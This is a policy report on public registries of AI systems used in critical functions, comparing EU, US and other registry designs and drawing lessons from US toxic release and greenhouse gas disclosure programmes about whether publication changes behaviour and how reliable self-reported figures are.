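# Public registries and disclosure rules for AI systems in critical functions

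## What AI deployment registries are

An AI deployment registry is a structured record of AI systems in use that a government keeps or has another body keep. Some governments call it a register or an inventory, and a few use "algorithm" instead of "AI" in the title. Registries are needed because of how organisations adopt AI. In the foreword to the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* by Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026), Robert Opp of the United Nations Development Programme describes adoption as building up through procurement, vendor platforms and office software, in many small choices that are hard to see as a whole.

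A typical register entry is short. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared 16 registers and international catalogues. All of them had fields for the system's name and the responsible organisation, and nearly all had fields for a description, the type of technology and the project's stage.

Not every system in these registries is in actual use, so the number of entries overstates how many are. Among records that gave a stage, Das and Guha found that 49.5% of systems were operational; most of the others were in development or on trial, and 6.5% had been retired. The US federal inventory includes such systems by design. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs the inventory, requires agencies to list systems from the development or acquisition stage until the year after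 they stop using them (*Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting*, 2025).

### Licences, incident reports and model cards

A registry entry records facts about an AI system but does not give permission to use it, as a licence would. US federal information systems, for example, need an authorization to operate, which is a senior official's formal decision to let the system run and to accept the risk. The federal AI inventory has a field for whether each use of AI has this authorization, but the entry does not grant it, and deleting the entry would not switch the system off. The EU's AI Act comes closer to licensing because it requires providers to register certain systems before putting them on the market, but filing an entry does not mean that an official has approved the system.

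An incident report describes one event after something has gone wrong. A typical case in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, is a wrongful arrest that followed a mistaken facial recognition match. A registry would list the same police system before the arrest, and even if no arrest ever happened. The two kinds of record are more useful together. Adams and colleagues cite a 46% rise in the database's reported incidents in 2025, but without a count of systems in use, nobody can tell whether AI became more dangerous, more common or more closely watched.

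A model card describes what a model is for, how its developers tested it and where it performs badly. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019, and one of their examples, for a smile detector, breaks down error rates by age and gender. Unlike a model card, a registry can show which shops or police forces run the detector. A registry could easily link to model cards, but *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) found no field for attaching one in the Dutch national standard, the standard shared by a group of European cities, or a detailed proposal for a German register.

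### Providers, deployers and use cases

In the AI Act, the provider is the organisation that develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own operations. Under the full definitions, which the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur reproduces, an organisation that has a system built for it and puts it into service under its own name is also a provider. Someone who uses AI for personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer.

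A city that buys a parking chatbot is the deployer, and the seller is the provider. A city that commissions a chatbot and runs it under its own name is both. The distinction matters because the provider knows how it trained the system and who bought it, but only the deployer can say which task the system performs, how many people it affects and whether a clerk checks the output.

The US federal inventory counts use cases, each of which is one AI system applied to one task in one organisation. An agency that uses the same language model to summarise medical files and to screen benefit claims has two use cases. But OMB lets agencies report each of 20 everyday uses, such as transcribing meetings or generating code, once for the whole agency if the use is not high-impact. The 3,611 US records in Das and Guha's comparison are therefore not a count of AI products or a measure of how much people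 use them.

### Three legal tests of what is critical

In this report, a critical function is an activity whose failure or misuse would endanger life, essential services or people's legal rights. Existing laws use narrower definitions and differ on whose loss counts.

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk AI systems, which include AI in certain regulated products and AI for listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. For infrastructure such as electricity supply and road traffic, the list covers AI used as a safety component. The Act originally defined this as a part that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property; artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows the original and amended wording side by side. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the duties for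 the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

In the US, OMB memorandum M-25-21 defines federal agencies' AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to services, health and critical infrastructure. The definition applies with or without human oversight. OMB also presumes that AI used for certain purposes is high-impact, including the safety-critical functions of infrastructure. An agency that disagrees about one of its systems must put its reasons in writing.

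The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers all information technology in finance, including AI, defines critical functions by their importance to the individual firm. In the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, a "critical or important function" is one whose disruption would materially impair a financial entity's performance, the soundness or continuity of its services, or its compliance with the terms of its authorisation. According to *DORA019*, an answer from EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions supervisor, each financial entity has its own internal taxonomy of functions, so there is no common list.

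A bank's credit-scoring model is high-risk under the AI Act because it affects whether people can borrow. Under DORA, it supports a critical function only if losing it would seriously harm the bank or its services. The US federal test does not apply to private banks, though the same model would be presumptively high-impact if it decided applications to a federal loan programme. Software that routes payments overnight could easily be critical under DORA but missing from the AI Act's list. A government that uses one of these tests for a registry will collect good information about one kind of harm but may miss the others.

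### Who reads a registry

Four kinds of reader have a use for a registry, and they want different things from it.

A regulator can use a registry to decide where to look first. For this, each entry needs to give the operator's name, a person to contact, the system's function, what it may do without human approval, and what safeguards are in place. Coverage matters most, because an inspector can ask about a system that is badly described but not about one that nobody reported. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) notes that a central record also helps governments find duplicated projects.

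Someone who has just lost a benefit payment may want to know only whether AI played a part in the decision and how to contest it. Adams and colleagues point out that without disclosure, people may not know that AI was involved. A searchable list of thousands of systems helps this person only if the relevant entry is in plain language and shows how to appeal. In Das and Guha's comparison, only the US inventory had a field for appeals.

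To compare operators' records with one another and from year to year, journalists, investors and rival suppliers need every record to name the organisation and vendor and to answer the same questions.

Researchers need the whole file in machine-readable form, with definitions and identifiers that stay the same over time. US agencies must publish theirs as a spreadsheet file, which is a good start, but OMB lets them remove the identifier for each use case. Without identifiers, it is hard to match records across lists. Das and Guha had to compare names, dates and descriptions to find out whether national and international lists described the same systems. They reviewed 490 possible matches by hand and could confirm 81.

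One public web page will not serve all four. Peljto and colleagues describe a Dutch study by Esther Nieuwenhuizen in which oversight authorities and civil society watchdogs found the published information of limited use, even though they are the readers best placed to act on it.

### From two cities to national registers

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first public AI registers on 28 September 2020. The Finnish company Saidot built both. According to *Helsinki and Amsterdam launch AI registers to detail city systems* (Wray, 2020), Helsinki's register initially listed chatbots that recommended books or answered questions about parking and pregnancy, while Amsterdam's listed a parking-control programme, a tool that sorted residents' complaints, and an algorithm that ranked reports of illegal holiday rentals for investigation. Entries covered the data each system used, how it processed them,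 the risks, and whether a person supervised it. Residents could send comments.

*Amsterdam and Helsinki become first cities to launch AI registers* (The Next Web, 2020) noted that the registers listed only a few systems. Peljto and colleagues summarise a critique by Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen, who objected that the cities had listed largely uncontentious office tools and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. The holiday-rental algorithm is a partial exception, since it steered enforcement against particular people. Their broader point still holds, that the people who select the entries also decide which systems the public can debate.

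The cities published a white paper to encourage others to copy them. National governments followed in different ways. In the United States, an executive order of 3 December 2020 required federal agencies to inventory their AI, and Congress later wrote this duty into the Advancing American AI Act. Britain launched its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in 2021 and made it mandatory for central government departments in 2024. The Netherlands opened a national register in December 2022. The EU's AI Act provides for an EU-wide database of high-risk systems, with a non-public section for law enforcement, migration and border control.

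### How far registries have spread

By 2024 the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, had mapped 69 active repositories worldwide. A 2025 survey cited by Peljto and colleagues counted 34 registers in the EU. These totals include city registers, and the lists vary widely in size. According to the OECD, the Dutch register lists more than 1,300 algorithms, while the British one has 131 records. Estonia's repository describes almost 170 use cases at nearly 60 institutions.

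Few countries legally require agencies to register their AI use. Of the 36 member countries that answered the OECD's survey, 35 used AI somewhere in government, but only Australia, Canada and Estonia had a mandatory central repository of use cases. Another ten had repositories that were voluntary for agencies. Six countries had a register open to the public.

The figure of three comes from survey data for 2023 and 2024. The United States, which has the largest national inventory in Das and Guha's comparison, did not take part. Britain is not among the three, although it has made its standard mandatory for central departments. A mandatory registry may also be closed to the public, as Australia's library of use cases is open only to members.

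Adams and colleagues measured whether countries require disclosure of their governments' own algorithmic systems. In data through September 2025, about 24 of 135 countries (18%) did, making this the weakest policy area in the index. By contrast, 58% had some framework on AI transparency in general.

Almost all of these lists cover only the government's own AI systems. A private grid operator, hospital chain or railway can use AI in a critical function without appearing in any of them. If a registry were extended to such operators, a detailed entry could help attackers or competitors as well as inspectors. Governments therefore need to decide which facts about scale, sector and autonomy to collect, and which of those to publish.

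Two older reporting regimes have dealt with versions of that question for decades. One is the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), a US programme under which industrial facilities report their releases of listed toxic chemicals and the government publishes the figures, beginning with data for 1987. The programme sets no limits on releases, so its record is direct evidence of whether publication alone changes what companies do. It is also evidence of how far companies' self-reported figures can be trusted.

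Nuclear material accounting is designed to allow for the possibility that a declaration may be false. Operators keep records of their uranium and plutonium, inspectors take their own measurements, and any gap between the recorded and measured amounts must be explained. Most of the detail stays confidential, so the system is a useful comparison for an AI registry whose entries need checking but cannot all be public.

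## What toxic release reporting changed and how far its figures can be trusted

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after the chemical disaster at Bhopal in India, as a low-profile part of a law on emergency planning. *Environmental Information Disclosure* (Beierle, 2003) describes its early success. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the US environmental regulator, first published the figures in 1989, covering about 22,000 facilities and around 6 billion pounds of toxic substances. By 1999 reported emissions had dropped by 46%, although the economy was growing fast, and EPA was calling the inventory one of the most effective environmental programmes Congress had ever passed.

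People who argue for publication as a policy in its own right usually cite that 46% fall. Researchers have since disputed how much of the fall publication caused, and how much was a change in reporting rather than in actual releases.

### What facilities file and what the public sees

According to EPA's *Factors to Consider When Using Toxics Release Inventory Data* (2025), a facility must file if it belongs to a covered industry or to the federal government, has the equivalent of at least ten full-time employees, and exceeds the reporting threshold for a listed chemical. For most chemicals, the threshold is 25,000 pounds a year manufactured or processed, or 10,000 pounds used in other ways. It is far lower for substances that persist in the environment or build up in the body, down to 0.1 gram for dioxins. The list has more than 800 chemicals and chemical categories, and the facility files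 a separate form for each one whose threshold it exceeds.

The threshold depends on how much of a chemical a plant handles, so a plant that uses enough solvent must file even if it captures nearly all of it. The plant must report how much it released into air, water and land; how much it treated, burned for energy, recycled or sent elsewhere; and what it has done to produce less waste.

Many of the reported figures are estimates. If a plant already measures its emissions, because of another regulation or its own policy, it should use those measurements. Otherwise it makes a "reasonable estimate", and a senior manager certifies the result. One common method is to multiply the plant's output by an emission factor, the average release per unit of output for that kind of process. Another is a mass balance, which counts any material unaccounted for as released. For example, a plant that bought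 30,000 pounds of a solvent, shipped 22,000 pounds in finished products and sent 7,000 pounds away as waste would report a release of 1,000 pounds. The method is inexpensive and often sensible, but a 3% error in the purchase records is 900 pounds, so the correct figure could be as low as 100 pounds or as high as 1,900.

Forms for each calendar year are due by 1 July of the following year. EPA publishes a preliminary dataset soon afterwards, before finishing its checks. According to EPA's *TRI Data Considerations*, the agency then freezes the data in October for its annual national analysis and adds later corrections the following spring. Anyone can look up a named facility and see what it reported for each chemical. The figures are annual totals, so a slow leak and a large release in a single afternoon can look the same.

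EPA counted 21,669 reporting facilities and 3.3 billion pounds of releases for 2023. Releases were 21% lower than ten years before, but about 10% higher than in 2021, according to Borst (2025), *EPA: Chemical pollution climbed in first years of Biden's term*.

### How publication could change what a plant does

Since the programme sets no limits on releases, publication can reduce them only if somebody uses the figures, or if managers expect that somebody will. *Environmental Regulation vs. Environmental Information* (Harrison and Antweiler, 1999) considers which groups might use the figures, and some seem unlikely to. Shoppers, for instance, would have to work out which factory made a product and then look the factory up.

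Investors are a more plausible source of pressure. They could take a high figure as a warning of lawsuits, clean-up bills or new regulation, and sell their shares. Managers would then have a financial reason to cut releases even if no shareholder cared about pollution for its own sake.

Neighbours can also put pressure on a plant. After the first TRI releases, some community groups bought newspaper advertisements to shame the largest polluters, and others negotiated agreements with individual plants. The effect of such pressure depends on who the neighbours are. Harrison and Antweiler cite a US study in which releases fell by less in states with larger non-white populations, and another in which voter turnout mattered but property values and education did not.

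Managers may respond without any outside pressure. Filling in the form can be the first time anyone at the plant has added up the chemicals it loses, and the published data let managers compare their plant with competitors. Officials can also use the figures to decide which plants to inspect or to argue for a new rule. In those cases publication leads to regulation, so its supporters cannot also count it as a substitute for regulation.

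These routes depend on different people seeing the figures. Residents and investors can act only on published figures, but officials can also use confidential reports, and a manager who notices a loss can act on it even if nobody else reads the report. A government that closes part of its AI register to the public, as the EU will for law enforcement and border control, gives up pressure from residents and investors and has to rely on officials and the operators themselves.

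### The evidence from share prices

The first well-known studies looked at the stock market. In an event study, James Hamilton (1995) compared firms' share returns on the day TRI data were first published, in June 1989, with the returns predicted from the general movement of the market. Firms with larger releases were more likely to appear in newspapers, and firms that reported to the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value that day. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen (1997) found that the firms whose share prices fell most on the news later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. A 1998 study of the chemical industry by Madhu Khanna and colleagues suggested that investors reacted more strongly as publication continued, because they could compare each firm with its own past.

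Together, these results link publication to share prices and share prices to cleaner plants. Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, found a weakness in the first link. EPA publishes every firm's figures on the same day, but the usual event-study statistics treat each firm's return as separate evidence. If bad news about oil prices arrives that afternoon, all the oil companies' shares fall together, so a hundred such firms may provide little more evidence than one. When Bui corrected for this in the petroleum industry, the effect of publication on share prices disappeared, and she could not readily distinguish companies that reported to the inventory from those that did not. Her correction covers one industry and does not refute Hamilton's result for the whole market, but it makes that result less certain than its frequent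 citation suggests.

House prices should also react if the figures tell people something new that they care about. Bui and Christopher Mayer looked for such an effect in Massachusetts, using repeated sales in the same postal areas, and found none that was significant.

*How Firms Respond to Mandatory Information Disclosure* (Doshi, Dowell and Toffel, 2011) examined which facilities improved faster after EPA expanded the list of reportable chemicals, which forced thousands of facilities to disclose emissions they had never published. Facilities close to their company's headquarters improved faster, and so did those with privately held owners. Both groups also made larger cuts in particularly harmful emissions. The result for privately held owners is hard to explain by stock-market pressure, since these firms have no public share price to protect. The result for headquarters fits local pressure,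 because senior managers live in the community that reads the figures, though it may only mean that engineers from head office can visit more easily. The 2011 draft is inconsistent about size, since smaller facilities improved faster according to its abstract but larger ones did according to its introduction. The study compares disclosing facilities with one another, so it can show which responded most but not how much disclosure reduced emissions overall.

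### Regulation as the rival explanation

Nobody tracked toxic emissions nationally before 1987, so researchers cannot compare the trend in TRI data with an earlier one, and no study design can fully make up for that. Reported releases can fall because of a recession, a different estimation method, a switch to chemicals that are not on the list, or a law unrelated to disclosure.

Bui tested the last of these on petroleum refineries, which suited the test because there are few of them, their technology is stable, and they cannot easily replace their main inputs. She linked each refinery's TRI reports for 1987 to 1997 with confidential census data on its production and its spending on pollution control. The refineries became cleaner without switching to unlisted substances or changing what they produced. But their toxic air releases rose and fell with the ordinary air pollutants, such as sulphur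 and nitrogen oxides, that regulators already limited. Toxic releases were lower where those limits were stricter and where refineries spent more on meeting them. This is physically plausible because equipment installed to trap smog-forming vapours also traps some toxic ones.

Refineries were also cleaner in states that had set their own goals for reducing toxic releases. Bui concluded that if the inventory did contribute, it was most likely because state and local governments used its figures to regulate more strictly. Hyunhoe Bae, Peter Wilcoxen and David Popp concluded in 2010 that states' own processing of TRI data mattered more than the release of the raw figures, which is compatible with Bui's conclusion.

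As in the United States, reported releases fell in Canada, by 36% in the first three years of the National Pollutant Release Inventory, which began in 1993. Harrison and Antweiler compared facilities under different regulatory and community pressures and attributed most of the reductions to traditional regulation. They could not tell whether the rest came from market pressure or from firms' expectation of further rules. They also found signs that some facilities had moved waste from one destination to another or replaced less toxic substances with more toxic ones, so a lower total does not necessarily mean less danger.

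### Greenhouse gas reporting as a better test

Later mandates on greenhouse gases allow stronger study designs, because each new rule left out some comparable plants and researchers could find emissions data from before publication. Researchers usually use a method called difference-in-differences. If emissions fell by 10% at plants that had to publish and by 2% at similar plants that did not, they attribute the eight-point difference to publication, assuming that emissions in both groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate.

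Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, compared facilities in the US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program with Canadian facilities, which had been publishing their emissions since 2004. In 2010 the US program covered more than 6,200 facilities responsible for about half of US emissions. After US publication began, emissions at US facilities fell by 7.9% relative to the Canadian ones.

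The study's timing helps separate the effect of measuring emissions from the effect of publishing them. US facilities started measuring in 2010, but EPA did not publish anything until January 2012. Tomar found no significant drop in emissions in between, which suggests that measurement alone was not enough. This evidence is weaker than the rest of the study because it relies on estimates of what the facilities emitted in 2008 and 2009.

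After the data became public, the facilities that cut emissions most were those whose figures looked high beside their competitors'. The response was also larger among firms that regularly looked up rivals' financial filings. Tomar calls this benchmarking, and found that worry about future climate legislation seemed to motivate it, since facilities with senators who favoured climate action cut more. Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the general public. The main readers of the figures appear to have been managers of other plants, an audience that few advocates of a public right to know had in mind.

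*The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) found an effect of almost the same size in Britain. From 2013, companies listed on major stock exchanges and incorporated in the UK had to put their total emissions in their annual reports. Their emissions fell by about 8% relative to those of listed companies elsewhere in Europe, with no significant change in gross margins. The figures came from the EU's emissions trading system, which requires verification and had covered the same sites for years, so a change in how firms filled in the new report cannot explain the fall. The site-level data was already public, but the new reports meant that readers no longer had to trace each power station or steelworks back to its owner. Firms may instead have moved emissions outside Europe, where the researchers had no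 data, or responded to other environmental reporting duties introduced by the same law.

Evidence from American power plants is less encouraging. *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel fired power plants* (Niskanen Center, 2024) describes a study that uses the federal programme's reporting threshold. Only plants that emit more than 25,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year must report. Emission rates at these plants fell by about 7%, but there was no reduction across whole companies, because firms with plants on both sides of the threshold shifted emissions to those that did not have to report.

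These are the best available estimates of the effect of publication alone, and they are far below 46%. They may understate the effect for toxic chemicals, which harm identifiable neighbours and are sometimes easier to replace than fossil fuel. Even so, anyone who expects an AI registry to change operators' conduct should probably plan for a modest effect that depends on entries being detailed enough for operators to compare themselves with one another.

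EPA had trouble repeating the TRI. Beierle followed three later disclosure projects, which covered accident risks, the movement of chemicals through factories, and compliance records. Political disputes led to cuts in all three, and he found it hard to conclude that other programmes could easily match the TRI. The clearest gains were in the information available to companies, agencies and campaigners who wanted to influence policy. Published data can also disappear. Environmental Integrity Project's *EIP Releases 2024 Industrial Greenhouse Gas Data After Trump Halts Reporting Program* describes how the US government paused its greenhouse gas reporting programme and proposed to cut the categories of facility it covers from 47 to one. The environmental watchdog had to obtain the 2024 figures through a freedom of information request.

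### Testing reports against monitors and first digits

All the TRI studies rely on the figures that plants report. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, checked those figures against EPA's own air monitors, which measure how much of a chemical is in the air at a given place. Plants had reported large drops in emissions, but the monitors did not always show similar drops. A mismatch does not prove that any particular plant misreported, since monitors also pick up emissions from traffic and from small firms that never file. But these other sources seem unlikely to explain the pattern, because their emissions would so often have had to rise just as the reporting plants cut theirs.

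Their second test used Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in numbers that range over several orders of magnitude. The expected share of numbers that begin with the digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which gives 30.1% for 1, 17.6% for 2 and 4.6% for 9.

A quantity that grows at a steady percentage rate spends more time with a first digit of 1 than with any other. A release that starts at 100 pounds and rises by 10% a year takes a little over seven years to reach 200, and its first digit is 1 until then. Going from 900 to 1,000 takes only about one year, after which the first digit is 1 again. Many natural and commercial figures follow this pattern. Numbers that people invent or round often do not, because people favour certain digits. A batch of guesses, for example, will probably contain too many figures like 500.

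De Marchi and Hamilton found that reports for lead and nitric acid did not follow the expected pattern. They concluded that plants were not giving accurate estimates for these two heavily regulated chemicals.

Lead reporting seems to have become more accurate after a 2001 EPA rule tightened its requirements. In *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014) ran first-digit tests on reports from before and after the rule. Accuracy rose significantly, which puzzled them because firms now had more to hide and apparently faced less chance of an audit and smaller penalties. They suggest that the rule made firms invest in proper record-keeping and that growing public concern about lead made them more careful. If they are right, clear instructions on how to count emissions can bring some of the improvement in accuracy that people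 usually expect from inspections.

Osiecki and colleagues (2024) reach the most favourable verdict, in *Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law*. Across 7,684 sites in areas with a history of flood disasters, the share of release totals starting with each digit differed from the share Benford's Law predicts by about a third of a percentage point on average. They took this as a sign that there was no widespread error or manipulation.

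That reading goes too far, because the test pooled all chemicals, and bad figures for one substance, such as those for lead in the earlier study, could easily get lost in the total. Multiplying every figure by the same number also preserves Benford's pattern, so if every plant reported half of what it released, the first digits would still conform. The test can therefore expose invented numbers but not a shared habit of underestimating, which is plausible when many plants use the same emission factors. The news organisation ProPublica reported that most of these factors are decades old, and that EPA's inspector general concluded in 2006 that they had significantly underestimated pollution from several industries.

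### Paper reductions and a false alarm in Portland

Some of the celebrated fall in reported releases happened only on paper. In a 1991 EPA study cited by Harrison and Antweiler, two of the three reasons that facilities gave most often for lower figures were lower production and a change in estimation method. A later analysis by Tom Natan and Catherine Miller found that more than half of the reported cuts it examined in production-related waste were "paper reductions", in which, for example, a plant reclassified a waste stream so that it no longer had to report it. Such reductions need not involve lying, since a firm that replaces a crude, cautious estimate with a better one will often report a lower number even if its releases have not changed.

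Reported releases can also be too high. In 2021, when ProPublica was mapping cancer risk from industrial air pollution, a Boeing plant in Portland, Oregon, with primary schools downwind, appeared as one of the worst places in the country. The plant had reported releasing 164 pounds of chromium compounds into the air in 2015, 1,954 pounds in 2016 and 5,556 pounds in 2017. EPA assumed that a fifth of this was hexavalent chromium, a potent carcinogen.

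None of the 39 people interviewed, including workers at the plant, had heard of such an increase, and Boeing had told Oregon's regulator that it released about half a pound of hexavalent chromium in 2016. The company had begun counting all the chromium materials it bought and had forgotten to subtract what ended up on the aircraft or in its filters. EPA staff had noticed the figures and contacted the plant, but took no further action after the plant told them the data were accurate. Reporters found the mistake because Oregon requires companies to hand over their calculations.

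ProPublica then tried to contact the 200 facilities that seemed to pose the greatest cancer risk. Of the 109 that replied, 29% said their reports contained errors. That rate doesn't apply to the whole inventory, because a list of the highest-risk facilities will include an unusually large share of those that overstated their releases, and firms are much more willing to correct an overstatement than to admit an understatement. The mistakes were mundane, such as entering a number in the wrong box or reporting purchases as releases. One was partly EPA's fault, because the form has a single entry for all chromium compounds, so a plant can't report that it emits only the less dangerous kind.

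### EPA's checks

EPA does more to check the data than the Portland case might suggest. Since 2013 facilities have had to file through software that warns them about likely mistakes. EPA's *TRI Data Quality Process* describes two rounds of checks after facilities file. In the summer, staff contact facilities with the largest releases, the largest changes from the year before or the highest risk scores. In the spring, they look for odd reports, such as the same quantity several years running, or no air releases from a plant that keeps a large stock of a volatile chemical.

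The spring checks also compare TRI forms with the same plants' reports to other programmes, including water discharge reports, the national inventory of air emissions and shipping records for hazardous waste. For the 2023 data, according to EPA's *TRI Connections*, the two rounds flagged almost 2,000 potential errors, about 40% of them through these comparisons. Facilities responded with around 1,000 revisions or late reports and withdrew about 50 forms. Comparing reports works well for catching forgotten forms and misplaced decimal points, but is less useful when a plant has copied the same poor estimate into both reports.

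EPA carries out virtual audits and on-site inspections, but Harrison and Antweiler cite an estimate from 2000 that it inspected only about 3% of reports a year. In the 1990s it also surveyed plants to check the accuracy of their reports, about 50 at a time according to Bui. EPA's *TRI Data Quality Reports* describes these surveys as voluntary, so the plants with the worst records could decline. EPA has taken more than 3,500 enforcement actions since the programme began, and ProPublica found that its penalties were almost always for failing to report. A wrong estimate is hard to punish when the law requires only a reasonable one and nobody has measured the true amount.

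The inventory is therefore more reliable for national totals than for single facilities. The totals are fairly stable. When EPA added a year's worth of late forms and corrections to the 2021 data, total releases changed by 1.5%. Boeing's 5,556 pounds would not be visible in a total of 3.3 billion. But a family living beside the plant needs that plant's entry to be correct, and single entries are the least reliable part of the inventory. An AI registry will have the same problem, because a person refused a benefit needs one particular record to be correct, however accurate the registry is on average.

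### Cost, and pounds as a measure of risk

*Toxics Release Inventory*, written by Logomasini for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, presents the critics' case. She puts the programme's cost at up to nearly $1 billion a year and argues that small firms bear too much of it. Her main example is Nancy Klinefelter, who ran a ceramic decorating business with 15 employees. Klinefelter told Congress in 2002 that she had spent 95 hours trying to understand the new lead rule and at least 60 more reconstructing how much lead paint the firm had already used. Her staff now had to track the paint by colour, because each colour contained a different amount of lead.

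The billion-dollar figure is the top of a range and predates compulsory electronic filing, but the complaint about small firms is harder to dismiss. The complaint is about a rule after which, Zahran and colleagues found, lead reports became more accurate. Tracking paint by colour is tedious, but it is the kind of record-keeping that they think improved the data, so the work that burdened small firms may also be what made the reports more accurate.

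Logomasini also objects that pounds are a poor measure of danger. The inventory counts waste in a secure landfill and liquid injected thousands of feet underground as releases. In 2003 land disposal made up 51% of the total. She gives the example of Charter Steel, which campaigners in Wisconsin ranked second in the state for toxic waste, at 2.6 million pounds. The waste was acid left over from steelmaking, and the company was giving it away to sewage works, which used it to treat their water.

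EPA largely concedes that the quantity released does not by itself show the risk. Its guidance warns that a small quantity of one chemical can be more dangerous than a large quantity of another, and that living near a reporting facility is not necessarily unsafe. EPA presents the figures as a starting point for further inquiry, and it has built a risk-screening model that combines them with other information. The model is a rough version of the risk-based system that Logomasini considers practically impossible.

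Pounds are also a poor measure of risk because even a small release can be dangerous. In 2023 the Indorama chemical plant in Port Neches, Texas, reported emitting about 8 tons of ethylene oxide, a carcinogen. That was roughly one part in 200,000 of all releases in the national inventory, but EPA estimated that the plant's emissions created an excess cancer risk of 1 in 500, twenty times the highest level it normally accepts. In August 2026 researchers working with the Environmental Integrity Project (2026) measured the gas at three nearby residential sites. Average concentrations over five days were 4 to 16 times the level that corresponds to EPA's limit of acceptable risk.

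Readers can draw such distinctions only if someone supplies toxicity and exposure information along with the quantities. Mulkey (2026), in *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark*, describes how a researcher at the Union of Concerned Scientists used EPA's risk estimates to identify 23 sterilisation plants whose ethylene oxide emissions raised cancer risk. The resulting map helped campaigners press for tighter limits. EPA left the cancer risk estimates out of its 2026 update to the national air pollution data, though it still publishes the raw pollution figures.

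## Deciding which AI systems must be registered

Toxic release reporting starts from a list of chemicals and a weight in pounds. AI systems have no comparable unit, so a government that sets up a registry must decide what one entry stands for, who files it, which systems count, how widely an operator must use a system before having to file, and who is exempt. A mistake in any of these decisions leaves systems out, and readers of the registry can't see which ones are missing.

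### What one entry stands for

Models are the easiest thing to count because few companies develop large ones. The AI Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the developer of a general-purpose model to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission publishes a list of the models that pose a systemic risk, but the list does not show where those models are used.

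The EU database of high-risk AI systems is organized by product, so a provider that sells one recruitment program to 400 employers files one entry. This requires little paperwork, and a regulator can see whom to contact if the program has a fault. But the entry doesn't show which employers let the program reject applicants and which check every result.

The US inventory lists AI by use case, which records that difference. Agencies that use AI most therefore have the most to report, and the boundaries between use cases are partly arbitrary. An agency could list a claims assistant as one use case, or list its reading, sorting, summarising, drafting and filing as five.

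A registry could also start from functions. The government would list tasks that must not fail, such as keeping tap water safe, and ask each operator which AI systems support them. Every operator would have to answer, even one that used no AI, and none could avoid the question by calling its software something else. But the list would miss systems that harm individuals outside essential services, such as a recruitment program. For infrastructure, it seems best to start from functions and record a use case for each AI system under them.

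### Who files

Under Article 49(1) of the AI Act, a provider must register itself and any listed high-risk system before putting the system on the market or into service. Under Article 49(3), a public authority or EU institution that wants to use the system must also register, by finding the provider's entry and adding its own use.

Private deployers have no such duty, as the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the database confirms. A bank that buys a model to score loan applicants does not appear in the database. The provider's entry lists the countries where it sells the model, but the provider does not have to name its customers or say how many it has. Someone refused a loan in Madrid could learn that the model is on sale in Spain, but not whether her bank uses it. Employers, banks and insurers are obvious users of several kinds of listed system, so the exemption for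 private deployers is probably the largest gap in the EU's design.

A company that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one takes over the provider's duties. An employer that uses a general chatbot to judge job applications might therefore have to register as a provider, and may well not realise it. The chatbot's developer does not have to help with the paperwork if it clearly told customers not to turn its system into a high-risk one.

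If only providers file, one company that knows the technical facts files in place of hundreds of deployers. But a deployer's additional filing can be short. A public authority gives its contact details, a link to the provider's entry and summaries of impact assessments that other rules already require. A private deployer's form could be even shorter, since the provider's entry contains most of the technical description. In the US inventory, agencies file for every system they use, whether they built or bought it.

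### The EU's test for inclusion

The duty to register covers only the Act's list of sensitive uses, so providers of high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, don't have to enter it in this database.

AI for infrastructure is on the list only if it is a safety component, and providers register it nationally. In July 2026, the European Union narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, and an explanatory recital adds that the provider determines that purpose. Under the new Article 6(1a), AI does not qualify if its users rely on it solely for non-safety aspects of things like performance optimisation, automation or convenience. However, under Article 6(1b), a system still qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety.

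The provider of software that times a city's traffic lights to shorten queues will probably describe it as performance optimisation. If a fault could give crossing traffic green lights at the same time, Article 6(1b) makes the software a safety component anyway. But if a separate device prevents this, the provider can argue that a fault would cause only traffic jams, which would take the software off the list. A city official might reply that jams delay ambulances. Article 6(1b) also omits property, which the main definition mentions, so it is unclear how the law treats an efficiency tool that could wreck a pumping station without hurting anyone.

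The classification rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Legislators blamed the delay on late technical standards and on member states that were slow to set up their authorities. In practice, registration seems likely to start in December 2027. Legislators did not postpone Article 49, which requires it, but a provider can hardly register a system as high-risk before the rules that define the category apply.

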